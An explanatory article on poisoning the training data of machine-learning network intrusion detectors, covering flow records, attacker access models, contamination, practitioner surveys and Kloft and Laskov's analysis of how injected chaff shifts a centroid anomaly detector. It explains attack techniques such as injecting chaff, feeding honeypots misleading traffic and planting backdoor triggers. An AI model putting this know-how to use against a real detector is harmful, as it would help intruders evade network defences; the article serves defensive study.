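# Data poisoning of network intrusion detectors through traffic the operator does not control

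## How an intrusion detector learns from network traffic

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on an organisation's network and raises an alert when any of it looks like an attack. The older kind compares traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that analysts write by hand. Many newer detectors use machine learning instead. A developer, who may be the network's operator or an outside vendor, gives a learning algorithm a large sample of recorded traffic, and the algorithm fits a model that tells suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic. In data poisoning, someone deliberately influences this training data so that the finished model errs in their favour.

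Network intrusion detectors are open to data poisoning in a way that many other learned models are not, because they learn from whatever traffic the operator records, and some of it comes from strangers. A bank that trains a model on its own loan files, by contrast, knows who wrote them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that derived signatures of computer worms from network traffic.

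### From packets to a training record

The data begins at a sensor, a device or program that records traffic at some point in the network. One widely used sensor is the monitoring program Zeek, which writes one line to a log for every connection. Such a summary of a connection is a flow. The manual page for Zeek's *conn.log* works through a real case. On 5 June 2020 a machine inside a network sent a query to the domain name system, which translates names into addresses, and about an eighth of a second later it opened a connection to a web server outside. The two machines exchanged three packets to set up the connection, the first machine sent a short request for a web page, the server answered, and both sides closed the connection in the orderly way. Ten packets crossed the sensor, and Zeek reduced them to one record, whose main fields are these:

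| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ts | 14:39:59 UTC | start of the connection |
| id.orig_h, id.orig_p | 192.168.4.76, 46378 | address and port of the machine that opened it |
| id.resp_h, id.resp_p | 31.3.245.133, 80 | address and port of the machine that answered |
| proto, service | tcp, http | transport and application protocol |
| duration | 0.254 seconds | length of the connection |
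| orig_bytes, resp_bytes | 77, 295 | content sent in each direction |
| orig_pkts, resp_pkts | 6, 4 | packets sent in each direction |
| conn_state | SF | normal opening and normal close |

This record holds measurements of the connection but none of its content. The request named a website and the program that asked for it, but the record keeps only the request's length, 77 bytes. The two machines at the ends of the connection determine nearly all of the measurements. Whoever opens a connection chooses how much to send, how long to keep it open and whether to close it properly. The byte counts also depend on what the endpoints put in their packets, because for TCP connections Zeek calculates them from the sequence numbers in the packet headers. According to Zeek's documentation, these counts can be inaccurate.

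Models usually train on statistics about groups of flows rather than on single flows. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) use a common method. They group all connections within a 30-second window that involve the same internal machine and the same destination port, and turn each group into one row of statistics. The row holds the number of connections per transport protocol and per connection state, and the sum, minimum and maximum of packets, bytes and duration. For each machine and window, they also count the distinct outside addresses and the distinct ports, because a machine that suddenly contacts hundreds of either may be scanning for a way into other systems.

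Suppose the machine in the example opens two more connections to port 80 in the same half-minute and sends 410 and 120 bytes over them. Its row then shows three connections and, for bytes sent, a sum of 607, a minimum of 77 and a maximum of 410. If a fourth connection carries 2,000 bytes, the sum rises to 2,607 and the maximum to 2,000, while the minimum stays at 77. Extra traffic can only raise a count, sum or maximum and can only lower a minimum. Severi and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert traffic but cannot change or remove what others have sent, so the attacker is limited to these changes. Each row belongs to an internal machine whichever side opened the connection, so an outsider who connects to an organisation's web server alters the server's row.

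### Two kinds of learned detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alert on traffic that departs from it. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. After training on ordinary traffic, it rebuilds ordinary records well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as a score. The operator sets a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. This design needs no labeled data, but it relies on the training traffic being normal, or nearly so.

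A traffic classifier needs labels. The developer supplies examples of benign and of malicious traffic, each marked as such, and the algorithm looks for a rule that separates them. Severi and colleagues study two popular forms, neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the verdicts of many small trees of yes-or-no questions. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual training procedure as

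f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

where x is a training record, y its label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign), f a candidate model and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label. The sum runs over all training records. The term ρ(f) penalises complicated models, and λ sets how heavily. Training picks the model for which the whole expression is smallest.

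Poisoning is possible because each record contributes one term to the sum in the formula, regardless of who sent the traffic. A record that an attacker produced counts as much as any other. An attacker also does not have to outnumber everybody else. A few odd records barely change the total where ordinary records are plentiful, but they may determine how the model behaves where ordinary records are sparse, because few other terms counteract them.

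*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes signature-based detection as matching traffic against predefined marks of known attacks, such as a port, an address or a protocol. Traffic cannot change a hand-written signature, which stays the same until an analyst edits it, but a signature catches only attacks that somebody has already described. An anomaly detector can in principle catch new attacks because it learns from recorded traffic, which also gives an attacker a way to influence it.

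### Concept drift and retraining

Most learning methods assume that the data a model meets in use comes from the same distribution as its training data, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. This assumption fails in a working network because staff change their habits, the organisation installs new services, and attackers change their methods. Developers therefore have to retrain the detector, which gives an attacker a longer opportunity to poison the data than training once on traffic from a quiet, closely supervised week would.

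This is called concept drift. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, define it as a change in the joint distribution P(x, y) of records and labels. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), the change can come from either factor. The mix of traffic, P(x), shifts when a company moves its meetings to a new video service, for example, while the meaning of a given kind of traffic, P(y|x), shifts when intruders adopt a remote-access tool that only the company's own technicians used before. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for changes in the behaviours themselves, and calls a change only in their frequency data drift. The narrower definition is useful because the meaning of traffic can change while its observed distribution stays the same, in which case comparing old and new traffic does not reveal the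 change.

The first symptom an operator notices is often a surge in false alarms. Zha and colleagues note that even small shifts in benign traffic can sharply increase them. The remedy is to retrain on recent traffic. According to *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026), some developers retrain from scratch on each new batch, some adjust the weights of the existing model, and some let a model label new traffic where human labels are scarce. Developers may retrain on a fixed schedule, update the model continuously, or wait for an alert from a drift monitor, a program that checks whether the distance between recent traffic and a reference sample has passed a threshold.

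Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues point out in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) that a drift alarm shows a change in the traffic but does not establish whether a retrained model would outperform the one in service. They set their alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from calibration windows, so about one in twenty ordinary windows would exceed it. In controlled tests on three public data sets, raising the new model's training sample from 512 to 2,000 records per class improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on benign and on malicious traffic, by between 0.38 and 1.67 percentage points. Automatic updating did worse than never updating in some of their artificial configurations, but in all thirteen replays of real traffic in its original order, always installing the new model did at least as well as keeping the old one.

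An operator has good reasons to retrain often and with little formality. But those reasons were established for traffic that drifts by itself, and Zha and colleagues expressly exclude drift caused by an adversary. The measured distance between two traffic samples does not depend on who caused the difference, so an attacker who sends enough unusual traffic might trigger retraining as well as contribute to its data.

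Retraining also gives the attacker repeated chances to poison the model. Vassilev and colleagues list real incidents involving a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each, the attackers crafted their data after the model's first release and counted on it to keep updating. None of these systems is a network intrusion detector, but the incidents show that attackers have exploited model updates.

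### Measuring the errors

A detector can raise an alert on benign traffic, which is a false positive, or miss malicious traffic, which is a false negative. The invented numbers below describe a traffic classifier after a successful poisoning attack. It was tested on 10,000 flows, of which 200 are malicious. Of those 200, 40 belong to the one intrusion that the attacker wanted to hide.

| Test flows | Alert | No alert | Total |
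|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Malicious, other intrusions | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Malicious, the attacker's intrusion | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that raise an alert, here 98 out of 9,800, or 1 per cent. Because nearly all traffic is benign, even this low rate would produce about ten thousand false alarms a day on a network with a million daily flows. The false negative rate is the share of malicious flows that raise no alert, here 50 (16 plus 34) out of 200, or 25 per cent.

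The attack success rate covers only the inputs the attacker cares about, and here it is 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent. Developers need this separate measure because the other two can fail to reveal the attack at all. If a developer's test data happened not to contain the attacker's intrusion, the false negative rate would be 16 out of 160, or 10 per cent, which may be the same as before anyone tampered with the model.

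The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker influenced, so the table cannot contain it. If the developer trained on 50,000 flows and the attacker influenced 50 of them, the rate is 0.1 per cent. Severi and colleagues report attacks that work at rates that low. The rate depends on what counts as a record. If each record is a row of statistics about one machine over half a minute, a single inserted connection influences the whole row, and the attacker's share of the rows can be much larger or smaller than their share of the traffic.

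### Kinds of attack

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems along three axes, and most later work builds on their scheme or a similar one. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit mistakes the trained model already makes. Poisoning is causative, while evasion, in which an intruder disguises traffic to get past a model already in place, is exploratory. Barreno and colleagues describe each type as a game with an order of moves. In the exploratory game, the attacker cannot affect the distribution that the training data comes from and acts only on the resulting model. In the causative game, the attacker also moves before training and so influences what the model learns.

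Poisoning takes longer than evasion. An evader can attack as soon as it has a disguise that works against the current detector, but a poisoner has to send the traffic, wait until the developer has trained on it, and only then attack. Barreno and colleagues call this wait the main limitation of such a plan. Backdoor attacks combine the two approaches. The attacker first teaches the model to associate some pattern with benign traffic and later adds that pattern to the intrusion, which requires control over data both during training and during the attack.

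The second axis is the type of damage. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so that hostile traffic gets through. An availability attack produces false positives until the system blocks legitimate traffic or, if it only raises alerts, until analysts stop trusting it. Barreno and colleagues describe an early attack of each kind on systems that learned worm signatures from traffic. Against Polygraph, attackers could put the same irrelevant features into every malicious sample used for training. The system would then treat those features as a necessary part of the worm and miss a later worm without them. Against Autograph, an attacker could make a machine behave as if a worm had infected it, then have it send packets that imitated legitimate requests, so that the system would learn to block those requests.

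The third axis is specificity, which runs from a targeted attack on one input to an indiscriminate attack on a broad class of inputs. The three axes are independent, which gives at least eight kinds of attack. Barreno and colleagues generally assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and often some of the training data, because they hold that a security analysis should overestimate the attacker.

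NIST's taxonomy keeps the same outline but not all of the vocabulary. In the latest edition (March 2025), Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They add the theft of private information as a third goal, alongside violating integrity and availability. They divide poisoning into availability attacks, which degrade the model's overall performance; targeted attacks on a few chosen samples; backdoors; and direct tampering with the model.

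The meaning of "availability" has changed. Barreno and colleagues used it for false alarms and blocked traffic, while NIST uses it for general degradation, whether through false alarms or missed attacks. NIST therefore classifies as an availability attack one on detectors in industrial plants that aims only to let real attacks pass unnoticed. Barreno and colleagues would have called it an integrity violation. The older sense is more useful to an operator because missed intrusions and false alarms do different harm and call for different responses.

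The newer scheme, however, divides attackers' capabilities more finely. It lists control over the training data, the labels, the model and the source code as separate capabilities, along with the ability to query a finished model. Someone who can only send packets past a sensor has just part of the first capability, since they can add records to the data. Whether those records reach the training set, and with what label, depends on the operator and the developer.

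## Who decides what enters the training data

The operator of a network chooses where to put the sensors, and the developer chooses which recorded traffic to train on. Other people decide what that traffic contains: the staff, the customers, the makers of the software on every machine, and anyone on the internet who sends a packet to one of the organisation's addresses.

### Append access and the stronger powers

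Append access is the power to add records to the training data by sending traffic, without being able to edit or delete any. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, contrast this "append" permission with "write" permission to the data itself. They give web applications as a natural case, because an operator can keep the data on a server secure but cannot easily stop outsiders from injecting traffic. Append access is the weakest of four powers that an attacker might hold over training:

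| Power | What the attacker can do | What it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Append access | Add records by sending traffic | A position from which packets pass a sensor |
| Write access | Edit, delete or replace stored records | A break-in at the data store, or an insider |
| Control of labels | Have malicious traffic marked benign, or the reverse | Influence over the people or tools that assign labels |
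| Control of the training code | Change the model whatever the data contain | A break-in at the developer or one of its suppliers |

Much of the earlier research on poisoned traffic classifiers assumed that the attacker could either supply the victim with a finished model or change the training labels. According to Severi and colleagues, these assumptions came from image recognition. They consider the first nearly obsolete in network security, because security vendors have grown reluctant to trust outside model suppliers and are likely to check the code and machines they train with. Attackers can still send traffic without either of these abilities.

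Append access also lets an attacker alter or displace other people's records to some extent. An inserted connection changes a row of statistics computed mostly from other traffic, and if the detector learns from a fixed number of records, each new record pushes out another. Kloft and Laskov study a detector with such a limit because one that keeps every record adapts poorly to legitimate changes in traffic.

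Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the exact state of the model. They argue that someone who can listen to the protected application's traffic sees roughly the same data as the detector. That is plausible for an intruder inside the network but much less so for an outsider who can only send requests. Severi and colleagues assume only that the attacker has a small labelled sample of similar traffic and, in some versions of the attack, can also query the finished classifier. Results for the better-informed attacker are best read as an upper limit on what the less-informed one could do.

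### Routes to append access

The most direct route into the training data is through a compromised machine inside the network. Severi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one or a few hosts and uses them to produce chosen patterns of connections. Such an attacker has reason to poison the detector even after breaking in, because an intruder on one laptop usually wants to reach other machines or send data out, and the detector can still catch either.

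An outsider can add flows to an organisation's log without breaking in, because anyone can send requests to a public server, such as the organisation's website, and each request is logged as a flow. The outsider also has some influence over the replies, since requesting a large file produces a large reply. But the outsider does not control what the organisation's other machines do, so this method affects only the records of machines that accept connections from outside.

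An attacker who controls a router, or another point where traffic enters the network, can do more than add records to the training data. They can delay, drop or rewrite packets before they reach the sensor, though they cannot change stored records. They can also send packets that carry someone else's address, so the developer can no longer rely on the address in a record to identify the sender. This matters for any defence that limits how much one source may contribute.

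Some developers also collect traffic with a honeypot, a decoy machine that legitimate users have no reason to contact, and use that traffic as malicious examples. An attacker who recognises the decoy can therefore choose some of what the model learns about attacks. The attacker might send the honeypot ordinary-looking requests so that the model learns to raise alerts on ordinary requests. Adding the same irrelevant feature to every attack might train the model to detect that feature, as in the attack on the worm detector Polygraph.

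Whichever route the attacker uses, their traffic enters the training data only if the developer keeps it. A developer who trains on a random tenth of the flows discards about nine-tenths of the attacker's flows, but the attacker's share of the training data stays roughly the same.

An attacker who tampers with a public dataset needs no presence on the victim's network. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, or posts a counterfeit copy of a genuine one elsewhere. The attacker could also infiltrate or bribe a company that labels data for others. In each case the attacker can change the labels as well as the traffic, which is closer to write access than to append access. Høyheim and colleagues take the danger seriously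 because good labelled traffic is scarce, so even a military security centre may have to rely on open data.

This does not really conflict with Severi and colleagues' view that developers are becoming more careful about their suppliers, since a developer may refuse every outside model and still download a dataset. A developer can check a download against the publisher's original, which exposes a counterfeit copy but not a dataset that was malicious from the start. Developers cannot check live traffic this way because it has no original.

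### The argument from lack of control

The case for treating append access as a general weakness of learned intrusion detectors rests on four premises:

1. The detector needs recent traffic from the network it protects.
2. Other parties, attackers among them, generate that traffic.
3. There is too much of it for people to check.
4. The learning algorithm treats the traffic it receives as representative of the traffic to come.

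If all four premises hold, an attacker can influence what the detector learns, but they do not determine how much influence a given amount of traffic gives the attacker. Each premise has exceptions, and some networks are much less exposed than others.

A developer could avoid strangers' traffic by generating the training data in a laboratory, where the origin of every packet is known, but the model would then learn the laboratory's traffic. *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's critique of machine learning for intrusion detection, argues that network traffic is far more varied than people expect and that a small laboratory network does not reproduce what a sensor records at the edge of a large one. Normal traffic also differs from one network to another. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) gives an example in which web activity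 makes up, on average, 13 per cent of the bandwidth at a network's internet border during working hours. A company that runs a video service would have a different figure, and a detector using the wrong one would raise alerts throughout the day.

Laboratory data is more useful for training a traffic classifier than an anomaly detector, because malicious software may behave in much the same way wherever it runs. But a classifier also needs examples of the benign traffic around it. If the developer takes those from the operator's own network, an attacker who can send traffic to that network can again add to the training data.

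Buying a trained model moves the problem to the vendor, who must have obtained traffic somewhere. The operator may also have to adjust the model to local conditions. Høyheim and colleagues mention tuning a model trained on a different dataset as one way to cope with scarce data. If that tuning uses the operator's live traffic, anyone who can send packets that reach the sensor can add to the tuning data.

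Training a model once and then freezing it reduces an attacker's opportunities to poison it, because traffic sent after training cannot change the model. An outsider would have to be active during the initial training period, which typically lasts days and sometimes weeks, according to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. But traffic drifts, so the operator eventually has to train again, which gives the attacker another opportunity. A profile that adjusts constantly gives the attacker the most opportunities. The guide describes an intruder who begins with small amounts of malicious activity and increases them so slowly that the detector learns to treat them as normal.

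The assumption that other parties can add traffic to the training data is weakest in a closed industrial network, such as the one that links the controllers in a water plant. No public server accepts requests there, so an attacker needs a foothold inside the network, such as a compromised controller or a technician's infected laptop. The machines also repeat the same exchanges, so an unfamiliar connection stands out. However, an attacker with a foothold may control a larger share of the data than on an office network, because there are fewer machines. If 20 equally active devices produce all the records, each supplies 5 per cent of them.

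The volume of traffic to check by hand is easy to underestimate. The botnet recordings from a university network that Severi and colleagues use contain about nine million connections, so an analyst who spent one second on each would need 2,500 hours. The operator could train on a shorter period that people can inspect, but the training data would then lack rare legitimate events. The guide gives the example of monthly maintenance that transfers large files. If the maintenance falls outside the training period, it will probably trigger an alert when it occurs.

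Inspection would not be reliable even if analysts had unlimited time. They can look for signs of attack, but traffic sent to shift the model does not have to contain an attack. A large download at three in the morning, for example, is a legitimate connection even if an attacker requested it to skew the training data.

The last premise is the stationarity assumption, on which most learning methods rely. Kloft and Laskov add that a detector that updates itself does not verify the data it learns from. A developer can instead discard suspect records before training, or limit the weight of each source, to keep an attacker from exploiting the assumption. These measures require a way to tell suspect records from unusual ones, which is harder when the attacker's records are genuine connections.

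### What one host can contribute

Suppose the developer turns each host's traffic into one record every 30 seconds. A host that is active all day then produces 2,880 records. If the network has 1,000 equally active hosts, they produce 2.88 million records a day, and one compromised host supplies 0.1 per cent of the data. A longer collection period does not change this share, because every host's records accumulate at the same rate.

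This is the low end of the range in which Severi and colleagues found that backdoors work. They cite earlier experiments on traffic classifiers that used poisoning rates of 2 to 20 per cent. Those rates would require 20 to 200 compromised hosts on this network, and an attacker who controlled 200 hosts would have little need to poison the training data.

The assumption of equal activity matters most. If the other 999 hosts are office computers that run for eight hours a day and the compromised host runs around the clock, its share rises to about 0.3 per cent. The number of rows per host also matters, because Severi and colleagues group traffic by destination port. If the other hosts are active all day and use two ports in each window while the compromised host uses 20, the compromised host supplies about 1 per cent of the rows. However, a host that contacts 20 ports every half-minute may well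 attract attention. The grouping also limits the attacker, because a thousand connections to one port within one window make only one row.

An outsider can reach the same 0.1 per cent without compromising a host. If one of the 1,000 machines is a public web server, an attacker who sends it one request every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, affects every record the server produces. By the usual definition, the attacker has influenced 0.1 per cent of the training data. But each record also summarises the requests of all the other visitors, so the attacker has much less influence than someone who controls the machine. Two attacks with the same poisoning rate can therefore differ greatly in strength.

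If a vendor trains one model for many customers, each host's traffic makes up a smaller share of the training data. Suppose 200 customers each contribute as much traffic as the network above. One compromised host then supplies 0.0005 per cent of the pooled data, compared with 0.1 per cent of its own network's data, and the attacker needs 200 such hosts to regain the original share. But a successful attack on the pooled data affects every customer's detector, including those on networks the attacker has never touched. The attacker can also choose the easiest network to enter, or become a customer.

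How much an attacker's traffic is diluted depends on how the vendor selects the training data. A vendor that wants its model to recognise unusual traffic may keep a small part of the ordinary flows and nearly all the unusual ones. An attacker who sends unusual flows then supplies a larger share of the training set than of the traffic. But the vendor, unlike a single operator, can compare customers and ask why a pattern is common at one of them and absent elsewhere.

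### When the intruder is there first

An operator who installs a learned detector on an existing network does not know whether the network is already compromised. The training data may therefore contain malicious traffic that nobody put there to affect the model, which is called contamination. It differs from poisoning only in intent, and the intruder may still benefit. If a compromised machine already contacts its controller every ten minutes when the training period begins, an anomaly detector can learn those contacts as normal traffic and raise no alerts about them afterwards.

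NIST's 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* calls the accidental inclusion of malicious activity in a profile "a common problem" with anomaly-based products. According to the guide, administrators can sometimes edit the profile to remove activity they know to be malicious. This helps only with intrusions they have already found. NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without completing it, saying that the comments it had received no longer applied to current technologies or threats, so the guide is little evidence of how common the problem is in today's products. But the problem comes from learning from traffic that nobody has verified, and newer models do that too.

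Contamination is particularly bad during first training because the operator has no earlier model to compare the new one with. An intruder who knows that the operator is about to install a detector could also poison the training data deliberately by increasing the activity they want the detector to accept. Høyheim and colleagues warn that a developer cleaning and labelling data for a traffic classifier may mark sensor records that contain a backdoor's trigger as benign.

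### Evidence from practice

Surveys provide little evidence of how often poisoning happens, though they show that practitioners know about it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who work with machine learning, 15 of them in IT security. Twenty-four said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. From their descriptions, the researchers classified five of these cases as attacks on machine learning and ten as data breaches or ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power. The other nine descriptions gave too little detail to classify.

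Two of the five cases, reported by 1.4 per cent of all respondents, involved poisoning. One respondent wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other wrote that employees of a partner company, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. That attack relied on control of the labels. Neither respondent mentioned a network detector.

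A third respondent described a problem closer to a network operator's concerns, in which one malware family was so common in the training data that it skewed a model. The model performed worse than its predecessor and disrupted deployment. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter rather than an attack. Still, the case shows that too many records of one kind can damage a model in professional use without anyone editing the data.

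Grosse and colleagues also asked why people considered poisoning irrelevant to them. The most common reason, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. One respondent explained that the data came from clinical studies the organisation ran itself, which is a good reason. The same answer could be a mistake for the operator of a network detector, because outsiders constantly add to the flow logs by sending traffic, even if they have no access to the server where the logs are stored.

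The same ambiguity affects a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which asked 271 practitioners whether third parties could access their training data. It concluded that research on poisoning and backdoors often assumes the attacker can alter an unrealistically large part of the training data. The single-host example supports this conclusion for rates of 10 or 20 per cent. But Grosse and colleagues also note that some attacks need little data, and that opportunities for attack may be greater than their questions about public access could show.

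The security and compliance company IO (2025) reported a much higher figure, announcing that 26 per cent of the British and American organisations it surveyed had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year. It polled 3,000 IT security leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. The figure is hard to reconcile with 1.4 per cent, even allowing for the rapid spread of AI over three years. It relies on respondents' own accounts, and in the 2022 survey only about a fifth of such claims proved to be recognisable attacks on machine learning once respondents described them. IO also sells services to organisations worried about such threats. Its figure covers AI systems of every kind, so it cannot serve as an estimate for network detectors.

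Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, another vendor's survey, measures concern rather than incidents. Among its respondents, 34 per cent named risks to model integrity, such as poisoning, among their main concerns about AI, and 61 per cent named the exposure of sensitive data.

A low count of poisoned network detectors would be weak evidence of safety, because an operator could easily miss one. The attacker has not broken into the data store, so the access logs contain no violation, and every record describes a real connection. If the attack succeeds, the only symptom is a missing alert, and the operator learns of the intrusion from another source or not at all. Even if the operator does learn of it, poisoning is only one possible explanation for the missing alert. The detector may never have been able to recognise that intrusion, the traffic may have drifted, or the intruder may have disguised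 the attack at the time.

To establish that poisoning caused the detector to miss an intrusion, an investigator would have to retrain the model without the suspect traffic and see whether it then catches the intrusion. That requires the original training data and settings, and some idea of which records to leave out. An operator who deletes flow logs after a few months cannot run this test on an older model. Even if the test implicates certain records, the investigator still has to show that someone sent them in order to change the model, and cannot do so from a log of addresses, times and byte counts alone.

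## How far injected traffic can move a model of normal behaviour

The centroid detector, a simple kind of anomaly detector, describes normal traffic by a single average and accepts whatever lies close to it. For this detector, it is possible to calculate how much an attacker gains from each record they add. Kloft and Laskov analysed how far an attacker with append access can shift the average, in a 2010 preprint and a 2012 journal version. They built on a 2006 result by Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph for a detector that never discards data.

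### A ball around the average

The detector treats each record as a point in space, with one coordinate for each measurement. From n training records, x₁ to xₙ, it computes the centre, which is their mean:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The detector raises an alert on any new record farther than a set radius r from the centre c, so the region it accepts is a ball around c. It adds each record inside the ball to the training data and recalculates the centre, but does not train on records outside it. An attacker therefore cannot make an attack look normal just by repeating it.

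The radius stays the same throughout. Kloft and Laskov consider this realistic because operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at the alarms. If the detector learned the radius from traffic, attackers could poison that too.

Suppose the attacker wants to send an attack A that lies outside the ball. They first send chaff, which is traffic whose only purpose is to change what the detector learns, until the centre has moved far enough for the ball to include A. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the relative displacement

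D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

where c₀ is the centre before the attack, cᵢ is the centre after i injected records, and a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from c₀ towards A. The dot product keeps only the movement in that direction, and dividing by r expresses it in radii. A displacement of 2 hides an attack that began three radii from the centre, because the edge of the ball is always one radius ahead of the centre.

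A chaff record moves the centre furthest towards A when it lies at the edge of the ball, on the line from the centre to A. Records further from the centre move it more, but the detector rejects any beyond the edge. A record off the line moves the centre partly sideways, and at an angle of 60 degrees the centre moves only half as far towards A. Because the ball moves with the centre, the attacker can place each new record slightly further towards A than the last.

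### The effect of forgetting old data

How many records the attack takes depends on whether the detector forgets. Suppose first that the attacker supplies every new record. A detector that keeps all its data holds n + i records after i injections, so each new record counts for less than the one before. Chaff at the edge moves the centre by r/(n + 1), then by r/(n + 2), and so on. The total displacement is

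D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) records, a number that grows exponentially with the displacement. This is Nelson and Joseph's result, which Kloft and Laskov prove in a different way. If the detector starts with 1,000 records, a displacement of 2 takes about 6,389 chaff records.

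A detector that keeps a fixed number of records, n, gives each new one a weight of 1/n no matter how many came before. Each injected record at the edge of the normal region, a distance r from the centre, therefore moves the centre by r/n. After i such records the centre has moved D = i/n radii, so the number of records needed grows only linearly with the displacement. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by two radii takes 2,000 records.

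This second formula is exact for a detector that makes room by subtracting an average record. Kloft and Laskov show that it also holds on average for a detector that drops a record at random. They argue that dropping the oldest record is no safer, because the attacker knows in advance which record will be dropped.

Dropping the existing record that most resembles the new one limits the attacker less than expected. Chaff should tend to replace earlier chaff and hardly move the centre, but when Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with a memory of 100 records and 500 chaff records, the displacement still grew linearly. It grew faster when each record had more measurements. With few measurements, the attacker's progress was comparable to that against a detector that forgets nothing. With 100 measurements per record, the rule was less secure than subtracting an average record.

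In a space with many dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away. The preprint estimates the gap between neighbouring records at roughly n^(−1/d) radii, where n is the number of records and d is the number of dimensions. For 100 records, the gap is 0.1 radii in two dimensions and about 0.95 radii in 100 dimensions. In the 100-dimensional case, each chaff record can therefore land almost a full radius from the record it replaces.

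### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

On a working network, innocent traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore let each new record come from the attacker with probability ν (the Greek letter nu), and otherwise from innocent traffic whose average stays at c₀. For the detector that subtracts an average record, each new record changes the expected displacement by

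ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

The first term is the attacker's constant push, and the second is the pull of the innocent traffic, which gets stronger as the centre moves away. They cancel when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, while moving it by 2 radii takes two thirds of the traffic.

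The table compares the three results for n = 1,000. The last column gives the share at which the limit equals the required displacement.

| Displacement needed | Chaff records if the detector keeps everything | Chaff records with a fixed memory | Share of traffic if innocent traffic also arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
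| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

The size of the memory affects how quickly the centre approaches the limit ν/(1 − ν), but not the limit itself. If the attacker sends 5 per cent of the records and the memory holds 1,000, the centre moves 61 per cent of the way to the limit after 1,000 new records and 94 per cent after 3,000, about 150 of them sent by the attacker.

The limit applies to the average over many runs. In a single run, the centre also wanders by chance, and it can wander further when the memory is small. For the same attacker and a memory of 1,000, Kloft and Laskov's formula gives a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit. With a memory of 100,000, this bound falls to 0.0024 radii. An attacker who can follow the state of a detector with a short memory could wait until chance has moved the centre further than usual.

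### Stopping when false alarms rise

The limit depends on the assumption that the detector accepts every innocent record, wherever the ball has moved. But as the ball moves towards the attack, some innocent records on the far side fall outside it. The detector ignores them, so innocent traffic pulls the ball back less and each chaff record has more effect.

Kloft and Laskov therefore study a second version, in which the detector can reject innocent records but the operator sets a maximum false positive rate, α. If the rate goes above α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. The limit on the expected displacement becomes

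(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic, a maximum rate of 0.5 per cent raises the limit from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, while a maximum of 5 per cent roughly doubles it to 0.108. The protection therefore needs a low maximum. The proof also assumes that innocent traffic is spread symmetrically around the centre along the direction of the attack.

For this to work, the operator has to know how many alerts are false. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured the false-alarm rate on a separate set of requests that they treated as innocent. For real use, they suggest holding back new traffic, perhaps for 24 hours, and estimating the rate before the detector learns from it. But nobody has verified that traffic either, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real attacks. An attacker could also send junk that triggers alerts in order to stop the learning.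 Kloft and Laskov leave this kind of attack out of their analysis.

### Real web traffic and real exploits

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. They drew a random sample of 2,950 from the 145,069 requests. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. Their detector counted every three-byte sequence in a request, which gives a space of about 16.8 million dimensions, although 250 were enough to capture 99 per cent of the variation.

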